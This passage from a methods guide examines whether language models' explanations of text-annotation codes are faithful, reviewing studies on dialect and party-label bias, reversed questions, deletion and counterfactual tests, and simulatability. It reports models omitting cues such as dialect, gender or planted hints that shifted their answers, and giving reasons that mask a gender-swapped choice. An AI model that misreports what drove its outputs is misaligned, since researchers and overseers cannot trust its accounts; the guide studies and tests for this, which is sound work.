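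In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested coding itself by having 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. The tests ran between January and March 2026. One experiment used two versions of each text with the same content, the first in Standard American English and the second in African American Vernacular English. The table gives the share of yes answers for the second version minus the share for the first.

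| Question | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

Some codebooks might define a professional tone as standard grammar, in which case the first row would partly reflect that definition. No sensible definition of anger or intelligence depends on grammar.

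Changing only a first name had much smaller effects. The most consistent penalty was on self-discipline, where texts with Black names received a yes 6 percentage points less often than the same texts with white names. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Apart from the name, the texts gave the model little evidence. In one, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and is happy with routine. A full interview answer would give the model more evidence, so the name would probably have less influence.

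Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, did the same with party labels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama models coded 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. They coded each statement without a party label and with each of four party labels. Attributing a statement to the Greens made a "positive" code 13.9 percentage points more likely, and attributing it to the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" code 17.2 points more likely. Whether this is an error depends on the codebook. "A modern and objective immigration policy" may well mean something different coming from the FPÖ, so the label should count if a team wants to code what the party meant, but not if it wants to compare the parties' language.

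These coding experiments did not count how often the models' explanations mentioned identity cues. Törnberg writes that models rarely acknowledge such influences when asked to justify their codes, but both of his experiments collected only yes-or-no answers. There is good evidence that identity cues shift codes, and good evidence from related tasks that explanations leave such cues out. The team has to measure for itself how often, under a particular codebook, a cue shifts a code and the explanation omits it.

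### Reversed questions

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when the prompt contains no planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of factual questions with the order reversed, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so one answer had to be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres for one order, but for the other it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

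The study covered 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy differed greatly between its two questions and the difference matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. By this standard, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These strict criteria would miss milder cases. The researchers acknowledge that reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, but they found signs that the lean towards one answer was partly present inside the model before it began to reason.

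Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of inconsistent answers to reversed questions, but in Anthropic's hint study it disclosed the hints it used only 25% of the time. These results are compatible, because a model can answer consistently when nothing in the prompt favors an answer and still fail to mention a hint that influenced it. A low rate on reversed questions is weak evidence of how the model treats a speaker's dialect.

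The method used to compare places on a map also works in interview coding, for any pair of codes of which exactly one must apply. The team asks the model in one session whether a passage shows the patient adjusting, and in another whether it shows the patient failing to adjust. If the model often answers yes to both, with a good argument each time, the wording of the question is influencing the codes and the explanations don't show it.

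### Deleting the words that the explanation cites

The explanation for the man with the calendar cites "I look at it in the morning and do what it says". If the team deletes that sentence and the model still assigns Adaptive, the code did not depend on it. Something in the rest of the passage was enough, perhaps the daughter's calendar or the interviewer's question about adapting. Deleting the question as well would help show which of these led to the code.

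An explanation may still be right if the code stays the same after the team deletes the cited words. If a patient mentions a calendar, an alarm and a pill box, the model may have used all three, so deleting any one of them will change nothing. A changed code shows that the deleted words mattered, but the explanation may still have left out other words that did too. The model may also be reacting to a passage that no longer makes sense after the deletion. The team should therefore also delete uncited passages of the same length and compare the results. If deleting the cited words changes 60 of 200 codes and deleting other words changes 50, the citations are not much of a guide to what moved the codes.

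The largest recent test of this kind comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B match records from ten datasets and score how much each field or word contributed to each decision. They then removed the top-scoring items and measured how quickly performance fell. The scores were only weakly faithful, and established methods that find important words by repeatedly altering the input did significantly better.

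The scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they used three different prompts to request explanations for the same pair of records, the resulting rankings of the fields often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also gave a second kind of explanation, an altered record that should reverse the decision. The two explanations of a decision largely involved different words, since the words that the models altered accounted for only 3% to 25% of the word-level importance they had assigned to the whole record.

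Matching product listings involves less interpretation than coding an interview, and the models had to express their reasons as numbers, which few coding teams would ask for. Altering every word of every passage takes a lot of work, and Teofili and colleagues reduced that work by up to a factor of ten by testing only the words that the models' explanations had picked out. A coding team can still use explanations in this way, as suggestions about which words to delete, but it will miss any cause that no explanation mentions.

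*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the idea to the steps of the model's written reasoning. Among the 16 models tested, general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus needed a given step for their answer less than 18% of the time when judging sentiment or solving school mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 needed its steps about 40% of the time on sentiment and 83–84% of the time on sorting news articles by topic, a task close to simple coding. Low figures are expected on easy texts, because a model can tell that a one-line film review is negative without any steps, but they do mean that most of the reasoning written about such texts is not needed for the answer.

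*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection to all such tests. It argues that existing methods for measuring faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that a model writes about itself, partly because the model's output varies from run to run. That variation is a reason to repeat each test and subtract the changes that occur anyway, as in the gender example. The tests still have some value, because a team that repeatedly finds that the cited words don't affect its codes has reason to doubt its explanations.

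### Asking for the smallest edit

A model can also explain a code by describing what would have changed it. The team asks the model for the smallest edit to the passage that would change the code from Adaptive to Non-adaptive, then has it code the edited passage in a new session. The session must be new because the old one already contains the code the edit is supposed to produce. If the model proposes "My daughter keeps the calendar now. I never look at it", its prediction is right only if it then codes the edited passage as Non-adaptive.

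Replacing the whole answer with "I can't cope at all" would change the code without showing what the original code depended on. The size of an edit therefore matters as much as its success. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to make edits that change the prediction but are no larger than necessary. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, simple tasks, such as predicting whether someone of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could collect a model's prediction for every input and work out the smallest edit that would change the prediction.

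When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the income prediction, 97% of the edits worked on average, but they were often far larger than necessary. In a similar task on house prices, o3 often turned a cheaper house into the largest and best-equipped one the data allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the prediction, only 36% of the income edits worked, because most were too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest edit that worked about 15% of the time. Rewording the request made little difference.

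Text lacks the sharp numerical boundaries of a table of ages and qualifications. The tasks in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) are much closer to coding. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the texts to reverse their own answers. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had seen no clear advantage for more capable models, but they compared models from different families and knew the smallest edit that would have reversed each answer. Nobody can list every possible edit to free text, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how much of the original text survived.

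Their most useful result for coding teams is that a prompt can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. When the model had to name the key words behind its answer and then edit them, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. Successful edits such as swapping "terrible" for "great" are also weak evidence that the model has any special knowledge of its own decisions, because any reader could have suggested them. A separate test is whether explanations help someone predict a model's other codes.

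### What an omitted feature does to a comparison

If the speaker's gender moves codes in one direction and the explanation omits this, the error becomes part of the difference that the study reports. Coding more passages then makes the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it. Omitting an irrelevant influence would do little harm if the influence were random, because errors in both directions would partly cancel out and coding more passages would help.

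Suppose the 9-point shift from the invented example occurs in a study with 1,000 passages from men and 1,000 from women. Half the passages in each group are really Adaptive, and the model codes everything correctly except for 90 women's passages, which it changes from Adaptive to Non-adaptive. The results will show adaptation in 50% of men's passages and 41% of women's, a highly statistically significant difference that comes entirely from the model's errors. Yet the model agrees with the correct codes on 95.5% of the passages, and kappa is 0.91. Each of the 90 wrong codes can come with an explanation about a daughter who keeps the calendar, and that explanation may be entirely true of the passage.

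An overall kappa can't show this, but separate figures for men and women might. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 when the statements were labelled with the centre-left party's name and 0.37 when they were labelled with the FPÖ's. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports coding errors that varied with the speaker's party, and its manual audit suggested that these often came from misreading the speaker's stance, more than from any ideological preference. Errors that depend on party distort a comparison of parties whatever their cause, and the study used a statistical correction to reduce them.

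### People misreport their reasons too

Human coders may be no better at explaining their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what would plausibly influence such a choice.

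Language models may also make plausible guesses, as the shoppers did. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether items in financial tables would raise or lower their predictions. Depending on the model, the answers matched the measured effect for an average of 29% to 57% of the items, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They suspect that the models relied on what names such as "profit" suggest. However, financial tables are very different from interviews, and the models were describing items in general instead of explaining a particular decision.

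Party labels sway human coders as well. Vallejo Vera and Driggers took their design from an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), in which ten people had coded the same 200 statements. The Green label made the human coders 22 percentage points more likely to code a statement as "positive". In the corresponding statistical model, it made the language models 46 points more likely to do so. The labels of the two centrist parties had no clear effect on the human coders, but both affected the language models' coding. For the centre-right party, however, the human estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the models'.

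The reply is therefore right that people's stated reasons are not a reliable record of what caused their decisions either. But this does not mean a team can trust a model's explanations as much as it trusts its coders, because research teams have never relied on coders' explanations alone. They also use double coding and hide information that might sway the coders. For example, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed the original party names from the statements before adding party names at random.

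A person who has coded a statement under one party's name will probably recognise it under another's, so each human coder saw every statement only once. A model in a fresh session has no record of the earlier version, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers could show each model all five versions of every statement ten times. A team can run the same kind of test on its own codebook before the main coding begins.

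If the test finds an effect, the simplest remedy, which also works for people, is to remove names, party labels and other identifying details from the passages before giving them to the model, then run the test again. That won't work for dialect, because hiding it would mean rewriting what the speaker said. In that case the team needs human codes for enough passages from each group to estimate how far off the model's codes are.

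## Testing whether the explanation helps predict the model's other codes

An explanation that omits one influence on a code may still describe the others correctly. Suppose the model codes the man with the calendar as Adaptive and explains that he consults it himself every morning. A reader would then expect Non-adaptive for a man whose wife tells him each morning what to do. If the model had instead explained that the family has a good system in place, the reader would expect Adaptive for both men. Both explanations fit the first passage but predict different codes for the second, so the team can have the model code the second passage to see which prediction is right.

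Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions its simulatability, because whoever makes the prediction is simulating the model. Simulatability tests provide the best evidence that models' explanations contain information about the models' behaviour.

### Normalized simulatability gain

The predictor, who can be a person or another language model, sees a passage, its code and a related passage, and guesses which code the model will give the related one. The predictor makes this guess both without and with the model's explanation of the first code. The guess without it matters because related passages often get the same code, so a predictor who simply repeats the first code may do well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the improvement as normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

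NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the predictor's unaided accuracy in place of chance agreement. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

Suppose a predictor guesses the codes of 200 related passages and gets 140 right without explanations and 158 with them. Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. This means the explanations reduced errors by a net 30%, which could come from correcting 26 predictions and making 8 others wrong. NSG can't reach 1 if the model is inconsistent. If the model gives a code other than its usual one 6% of the time, even the best possible predictor is right only 94% of the time, and NSG can't exceed (0.94 − 0.70)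 / 0.30 = 0.80.

### Explanations from 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each. The models read short descriptions and chose between two answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit. Except in the self-driving dilemmas, the related case was another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five language models served as predictors. The table shows their average accuracy for some of the 18 models, and how often all five were wrong even with the explanation.

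| Model explaining its answers | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

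Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but larger models did no better beyond a modest size. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The label is a little strong, since all five may have been wrong beforehand too, but it fits some of the cases. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men in the car, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to drive straight on and explained that a car should generally keep to its path. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

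NSG also varied greatly between datasets, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions worse. On a supplementary set of written questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Interview coding resembles these questions more than a list of a patient's test results, so a coding team can't count on an NSG of 30%.

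### Whether another model's explanation would do as well

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
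| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than another model's explanations did. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. For an employee with more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

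The researchers take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, since the table shows that another model's explanation achieves roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Much of the help must therefore come from reasons that many models share, or from a general effect on the predictors. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

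Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger advantage for a model's own text over another model's. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Explanations written after the answer raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's own answers and about 18 when it predicted the other models' answers.

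This seems to favour explanation-first prompts, but some of the gain may have come from reasoning that contained the answer. In Hong and Roth's example of a successful prediction, the reasoning already discusses the office that the follow-up question asks about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the opposite for Qwen 3, whose explanations to the user predicted its answers better than its much longer reasoning traces did.

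### How much depends on the predictor

Explanations have less room to help a predictor that already does well without them. In the experiment with 18 models, the three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones about 5. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a predictor model can ignore the explanation and rely on its prior knowledge of the task. A small gain may therefore mean only that the predictor didn't use the explanation.

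*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations did not improve prediction. It tested open-ended explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B with five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. The paper suggests that different tasks may explain the contrast with the earlier positive result. Its tasks used transcripts of model behaviour rather than records with a few fixed features, so its result is hard to dismiss for interview coding.

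Human predictors are more relevant to a coding team, but there is little evidence on them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the next question. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

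### A small version for a coding team

A team can run this test on its own codebook. A researcher takes one passage that the model has coded and, before reading the explanation, predicts the model's codes for ten other passages. The researcher then reads the explanation, writes down the rule it implies, and uses that rule to predict the ten codes again. The model codes each of the ten passages in a new session with the study's prompt, and the team compares both sets of predictions with the model's codes. The researcher should predict the model's code even where they would choose a different one.

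For the man with the calendar, the rule might be "Adaptive if the patient does something to cope, even with help." In the invented results below, A means Adaptive and N means Non-adaptive.

| Passage, shortened | Prediction without explanation | Prediction from the rule | Model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sets a phone alarm for his tablets | A | A | A |
| She writes visitors' names in a notebook | A | A | A |
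| He shops from a list that his son writes | A | A | A |
| She asks a neighbour to remind her of the date | A | A | A |
| He keeps missing appointments and has no way to track them | N | N | N |
| She gets lost on the way to the shop every week | N | N | N |
| His wife hands him his tablets at breakfast | A | N | N |
| A neighbour phones to tell her when to eat | A | N | N |
| Asked how she has adapted: "My son does everything now" | N | N | A |
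| Asked how he has adapted: "My wife sees to all that" | N | N | A |

The rule raises the number of correct predictions from six to eight, so NSG is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50. That figure means little with ten passages. The rule changed only two predictions, and if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would help one time in four. The team would have to repeat the exercise with many explanations to estimate NSG.

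The individual errors are more useful. The rule fails on the two passages where the interviewer used the word "adapted", which suggests that the question is influencing the code. The team can check this by rewording the question and having the model code the passages again.

The choice of passages affects the result. In Hong and Roth's study with human predictors, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the follow-up questions were made. Codes for near-copies of the first passage are easy to predict without the explanation, while very different passages may involve considerations that weren't relevant to the first and so weren't explained. The ten passages should therefore include some that fit the rule, some that don't, and several borderline cases, from different speakers and interviewers.

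Writing down the rule also reveals empty explanations. An explanation such as "the patient is adjusting to his condition" only restates the code, so nobody can use it to predict other codes. As a control, a second researcher can predict the same ten codes from another model's explanation. If those predictions are just as good, the team has learned nothing specific to the first model from its explanation.

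### The dispute over what such tests establish

*From Plausible to Actionable* objects to existing faithfulness tests partly because a model's output varies between runs, but researchers can measure how much this matters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* collected repeated answers and estimated that inconsistency alone would limit NSG to 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

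Another objection is that passages that look alike to a person may differ for the model, since even a missing comma can change its output. A prediction may then fail because of the new passage's wording, even though the explanation was reasonable. But the test should reveal this sensitivity too, because if a comma can turn Adaptive into Non-adaptive, an explanation that mentions only the calendar is incomplete. The team can have the model code lightly reworded copies of its passages to see how often this happens.

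The paper's remaining objection is to tests that delete or alter words. A model may fill the gap from what it learned in training, and still call a review negative after every negative word is gone. This is a good reason for caution about deletion tests, but a much weaker objection to predicting the model's codes for real passages, which can be used unaltered. The paper mentions simulatability but sets it aside on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

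Given these doubts, the paper recommends that researchers also judge explanations by their actionability, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. It describes actionability as a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a team that accepts the paper's criticism of the tests has little way of knowing which explanations are safe to act on.

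The paper also suggests treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, which partly resolves this. A good argument can help a coder decide whether Adaptive fits the passage, regardless of why the model produced that argument. But a researcher who wants to know why women receive the code less often than men still needs an explanation that correctly identifies the cause.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour. That is reasonable, but an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. For example, GPT-5.2's explanations can help predict Claude's answers, even though GPT-5.2 has no access to what happens inside Claude. Successful predictions show that an explanation describes a pattern in the model's decisions, which is valuable to a coding team even if the explanation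 doesn't record how the model reached any particular decision.

### Good predictions and a hidden bias

An explanation can describe the main pattern well and still omit a feature that biases a few codes. In the earlier example, the model wrongly changes 9 in every 100 women's passages from Adaptive to Non-adaptive. Suppose a team tests the rule about patients doing something themselves on 100 passages from men and 100 from women, and the rule correctly predicts every code except those nine. Accuracy is then 191/200, or 95.5%. If accuracy was 70% without the explanation, NSG is 0.255 / 0.30 = 0.85, far above any result in the experiment with 18 models, even though the explanation never mentions gender and the model still miscodes the same nine women's passages.

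The team would notice the problem if it broke down the errors by speaker, because all nine are in women's passages and go in the same direction. With ten passages, it would probably see one such error or none. If all the passages came from the same woman, gender wouldn't vary, so the test couldn't separate its effect from the effect of anything else about her.

Changing education or occupation in the income dataset made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing race, sex or age did not. This suggests that the models were worse at describing how they used complicated, relevant features than at disclosing their use of sensitive ones. The result is mildly reassuring, but it is an average over one dataset, and GPT-5.2's choice between the men and the women shows that exceptions occur. A team that suspects a particular feature is influencing the codes still has to test it directly.

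### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train models to give more faithful explanations, though so far the benefits carry over only partly to new tasks. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) studied two older open models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time to find the word that most influenced the model's answer. They then trained the model to name that word, and tested whether blanking out the word it named changed the answer.

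For the larger model, training raised the share of explanations that passed this test on tweets from 14.0% to 25.5%. That is low, but even the words chosen as training examples passed only about 30% of the time, since one word rarely decides an answer alone. When the task in both training and testing was to replace a word to reverse the answer, the share rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Results got worse for some other combinations of model, task and type of explanation. Training on tweets also improved how well the model named words on the two other tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points, but the other types of explanation did not reliably improve on new tasks. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the trained explanations helped anyone predict the model's answers.

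Two studies from 2026 directly trained models to give explanations that help predict their answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The effect was large with planted hints. On one task, the share of hint-driven answers that the second model could recognise from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. With more general changes to the questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points.

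The improvement on hints carried over to other datasets and to hints the model had not seen in training, but not to the general changes. It hardly extended to hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Ordinary variation between interview passages is closer to the general changes than to planted hints, so a coding team should expect the smaller benefit.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to state general rules for when it would refuse a request, a task similar to asking a model for the rule behind a code. On 400 borderline requests, NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. The rules also became more consistent with the model's behaviour in two categories of request left out of the training. Without safeguards, however, the model tended to give "be safe" as its rule for everything, which is arguably accurate but almost useless for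 predicting which requests it will refuse.

*Would this change your answer?* found that training made explanations more specific and confident, but they were often wrong. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had done better without them. Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours and patterns that take many samples to detect. A shift that affects 9 in 100 women's passages would take many samples to detect, so a model trained to explain itself could still leave it out.

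## Using explanations to repair the codebook

Human coders rarely work from the written codebook alone. They also rely on training sessions and team discussions that settled difficult cases, and some of those decisions are never written down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives an example from a codebook for statements about European Council summits. The original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Like those independent coders, a language model has only the written text, so its explanations can show which cases the codebook doesn't settle.

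A team can use the explanations to repair the codebook in six steps:

1. Two people code a development sample of perhaps 100 passages. The model codes the same passages and explains each code.
2. The team reads the explanations for the passages on which the model and the humans differ, alongside the passage and the definition.
3. It names the misreading in one sentence, such as "The model counts any use of a calendar as adjusting, even if somebody else keeps the calendar."
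4. If the definition is at fault, the team revises it and logs the old wording, the new wording and the reason. It makes one revision at a time, so that it can see the effect of each.
5. The model recodes the whole development sample, including the passages it coded correctly before.
6. After the last revision, the model codes held-out passages, which the team has not used for revising, and the team compares the results with human codes.

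The fourth step takes the most judgement, because a disagreement doesn't always mean the definition is faulty. If the definition clearly supports the human code, Tai and Li count the disagreement as a model error. If it supports the model's code, or if the humans coded similar passages differently, the team needs to recheck the human codes. Sometimes the definition gives no basis for choosing, and the team has to make a new decision about the concept. Tai and Li revise a definition only when most of the five to ten passages they review show the same problem with the same clause.

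### GPT-3.5 and 100 Trump tweets

Chew and colleagues provide the most fully documented case. GPT-3.5 coded 100 randomly drawn tweets from the first two years of Donald Trump's presidency, using 13 yes-or-no codes from an earlier study. It applied one code at a time and gave a reason for each answer. The prompt ended with "Code:", so the model presumably answered before it explained. The researchers compared its answers with the original study's codes and with a second set their colleagues assigned using the codebook.

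In these four cases, both sets of human codes agreed and the model differed:

| Code | What the tweet mentions | Human codes | Model's code and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate family | Kirstjen Nielsen, Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Yes: she belongs to Trump's "political family" |
| Individual person | The Democrats | No | Yes: a party is a group of individuals |
| Police | Florida Highway Patrol troopers | Yes | No: they are a specific branch of law enforcement |
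| Immigration | Border security | Yes | No: border security is not necessarily immigration |

The explanation about the troopers points to a gap in the definition, which asks for references to "police or individual police officers" without saying which agencies count. A team could add state troopers and sheriffs. The other three definitions are less clearly at fault, because they already specify immediate family, a single person and the southern border. Chew and colleagues nevertheless consider the code for individuals a codebook problem that clarification could fix, whereas by Tai and Li's test it looks more like a model error. A team could check by adding "A party or other group does not count" and recoding. Chew and colleagues' case shows how explanations help to diagnose a problem. They publish their original and rewritten definitions but report no comparison of the codes before and after,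 so we can't tell whether the repairs work.

Some explanations revealed problems that no definition could fix. The model coded a tweet containing "Lowest black unemployment in history" as using a hashtag, and cited "#Lowest", which was not in the tweet. It also coded a tweet containing "I LOVE YOU ALL!" as having no words in capitals. Chew and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-3.5 receiving text as words and word fragments instead of letters. They recommend a simple pattern search for such codes.

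In another case, a tweet quoted a judge's ruling that Trump had the right to end DACA, a programme for immigrants who came to the United States as children. Both human coders coded the tweet as not about immigration. The model coded it as about immigration and explained what DACA was. The model's answer fits the codebook, under which the answer is yes whenever Trump is clearly referring to immigration, even if he doesn't use the word.

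*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports cases similar to the DACA tweet in educators' messages. An expert compared human and model codes without knowing which were which, and preferred the human codes 51.5% of the time. For several codes, the expert preferred the model's reading even though the human coders agreed with each other. A team still needs rules for when to change a human code because of an explanation, but it can already use the DACA tweet as an example in the codebook.

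### What the agreement figures missed

Chew and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 because a few disagreements on a rare code can sharply lower Cohen's kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no code as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. The kappa values below are calculated from their published counts and AC1 values.

| Code | Yes answers, original coders / model | AC1 between humans | AC1, original coders and model | Kappa, original coders and model |
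|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag | 12 / 57 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| At sign | 29 / 51 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Words in capitals | 26 / 48 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Individual person | 42 / 57 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Immediate family | 5 / 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Police | 4 / 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Immigration | 7 / 8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The model clearly failed on hashtags, where the counts imply that it found all 12 tweets with hashtags and added 45 without any. The code for immediate family looks nearly perfect on AC1, but the model found only two of the five tweets that the original coders had marked and added the one about Nielsen. With so few yes answers, AC1 puts chance agreement at 0.08, while kappa puts it at 0.92. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, criticises the choice of AC1 because it effectively rewards agreement that a code is absent. A team that read explanations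 only for codes with a low AC1 would have missed the "political family".

Chew and colleagues also tried to find bad codes before any human had coded the tweets. They reasoned that a model that didn't understand a yes-or-no question would answer at random, saying yes about half the time. For each code, they used a binomial test to check whether the share of yes answers differed significantly from 50%. It did not for four codes (hashtags, at signs, capitals and individuals), which also had the lowest agreement with the human codes.

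The same test raised two false alarms on reports about water quality in Ukraine. Of 100 texts, the model answered yes to environmental problems for 53 and to pollution for 47, but its explanations showed that it was applying both concepts sensibly. The test can't distinguish guessing from a code that applies to about half the texts. With 100 texts, any count of yes answers from 40 to 60 raises the alarm. The original coders found an individual in 42 of the tweets, so a model that matched them perfectly would have raised it too. The test would also miss a model that consistently misread a definition and answered yes 20% of the time.

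Current models make surface errors such as the invented hashtag far less often. GPT-4's mean kappa on Dunivin's codes about W.E.B. Du Bois was already twice GPT-3.5's with the same prompts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in three studies, models and humans disagreed mainly on texts that also divided the human coders. People rarely disagree about whether a tweet contains a hashtag, so models that still invented hashtags would also disagree with human coders on texts where the coders agreed with each other.

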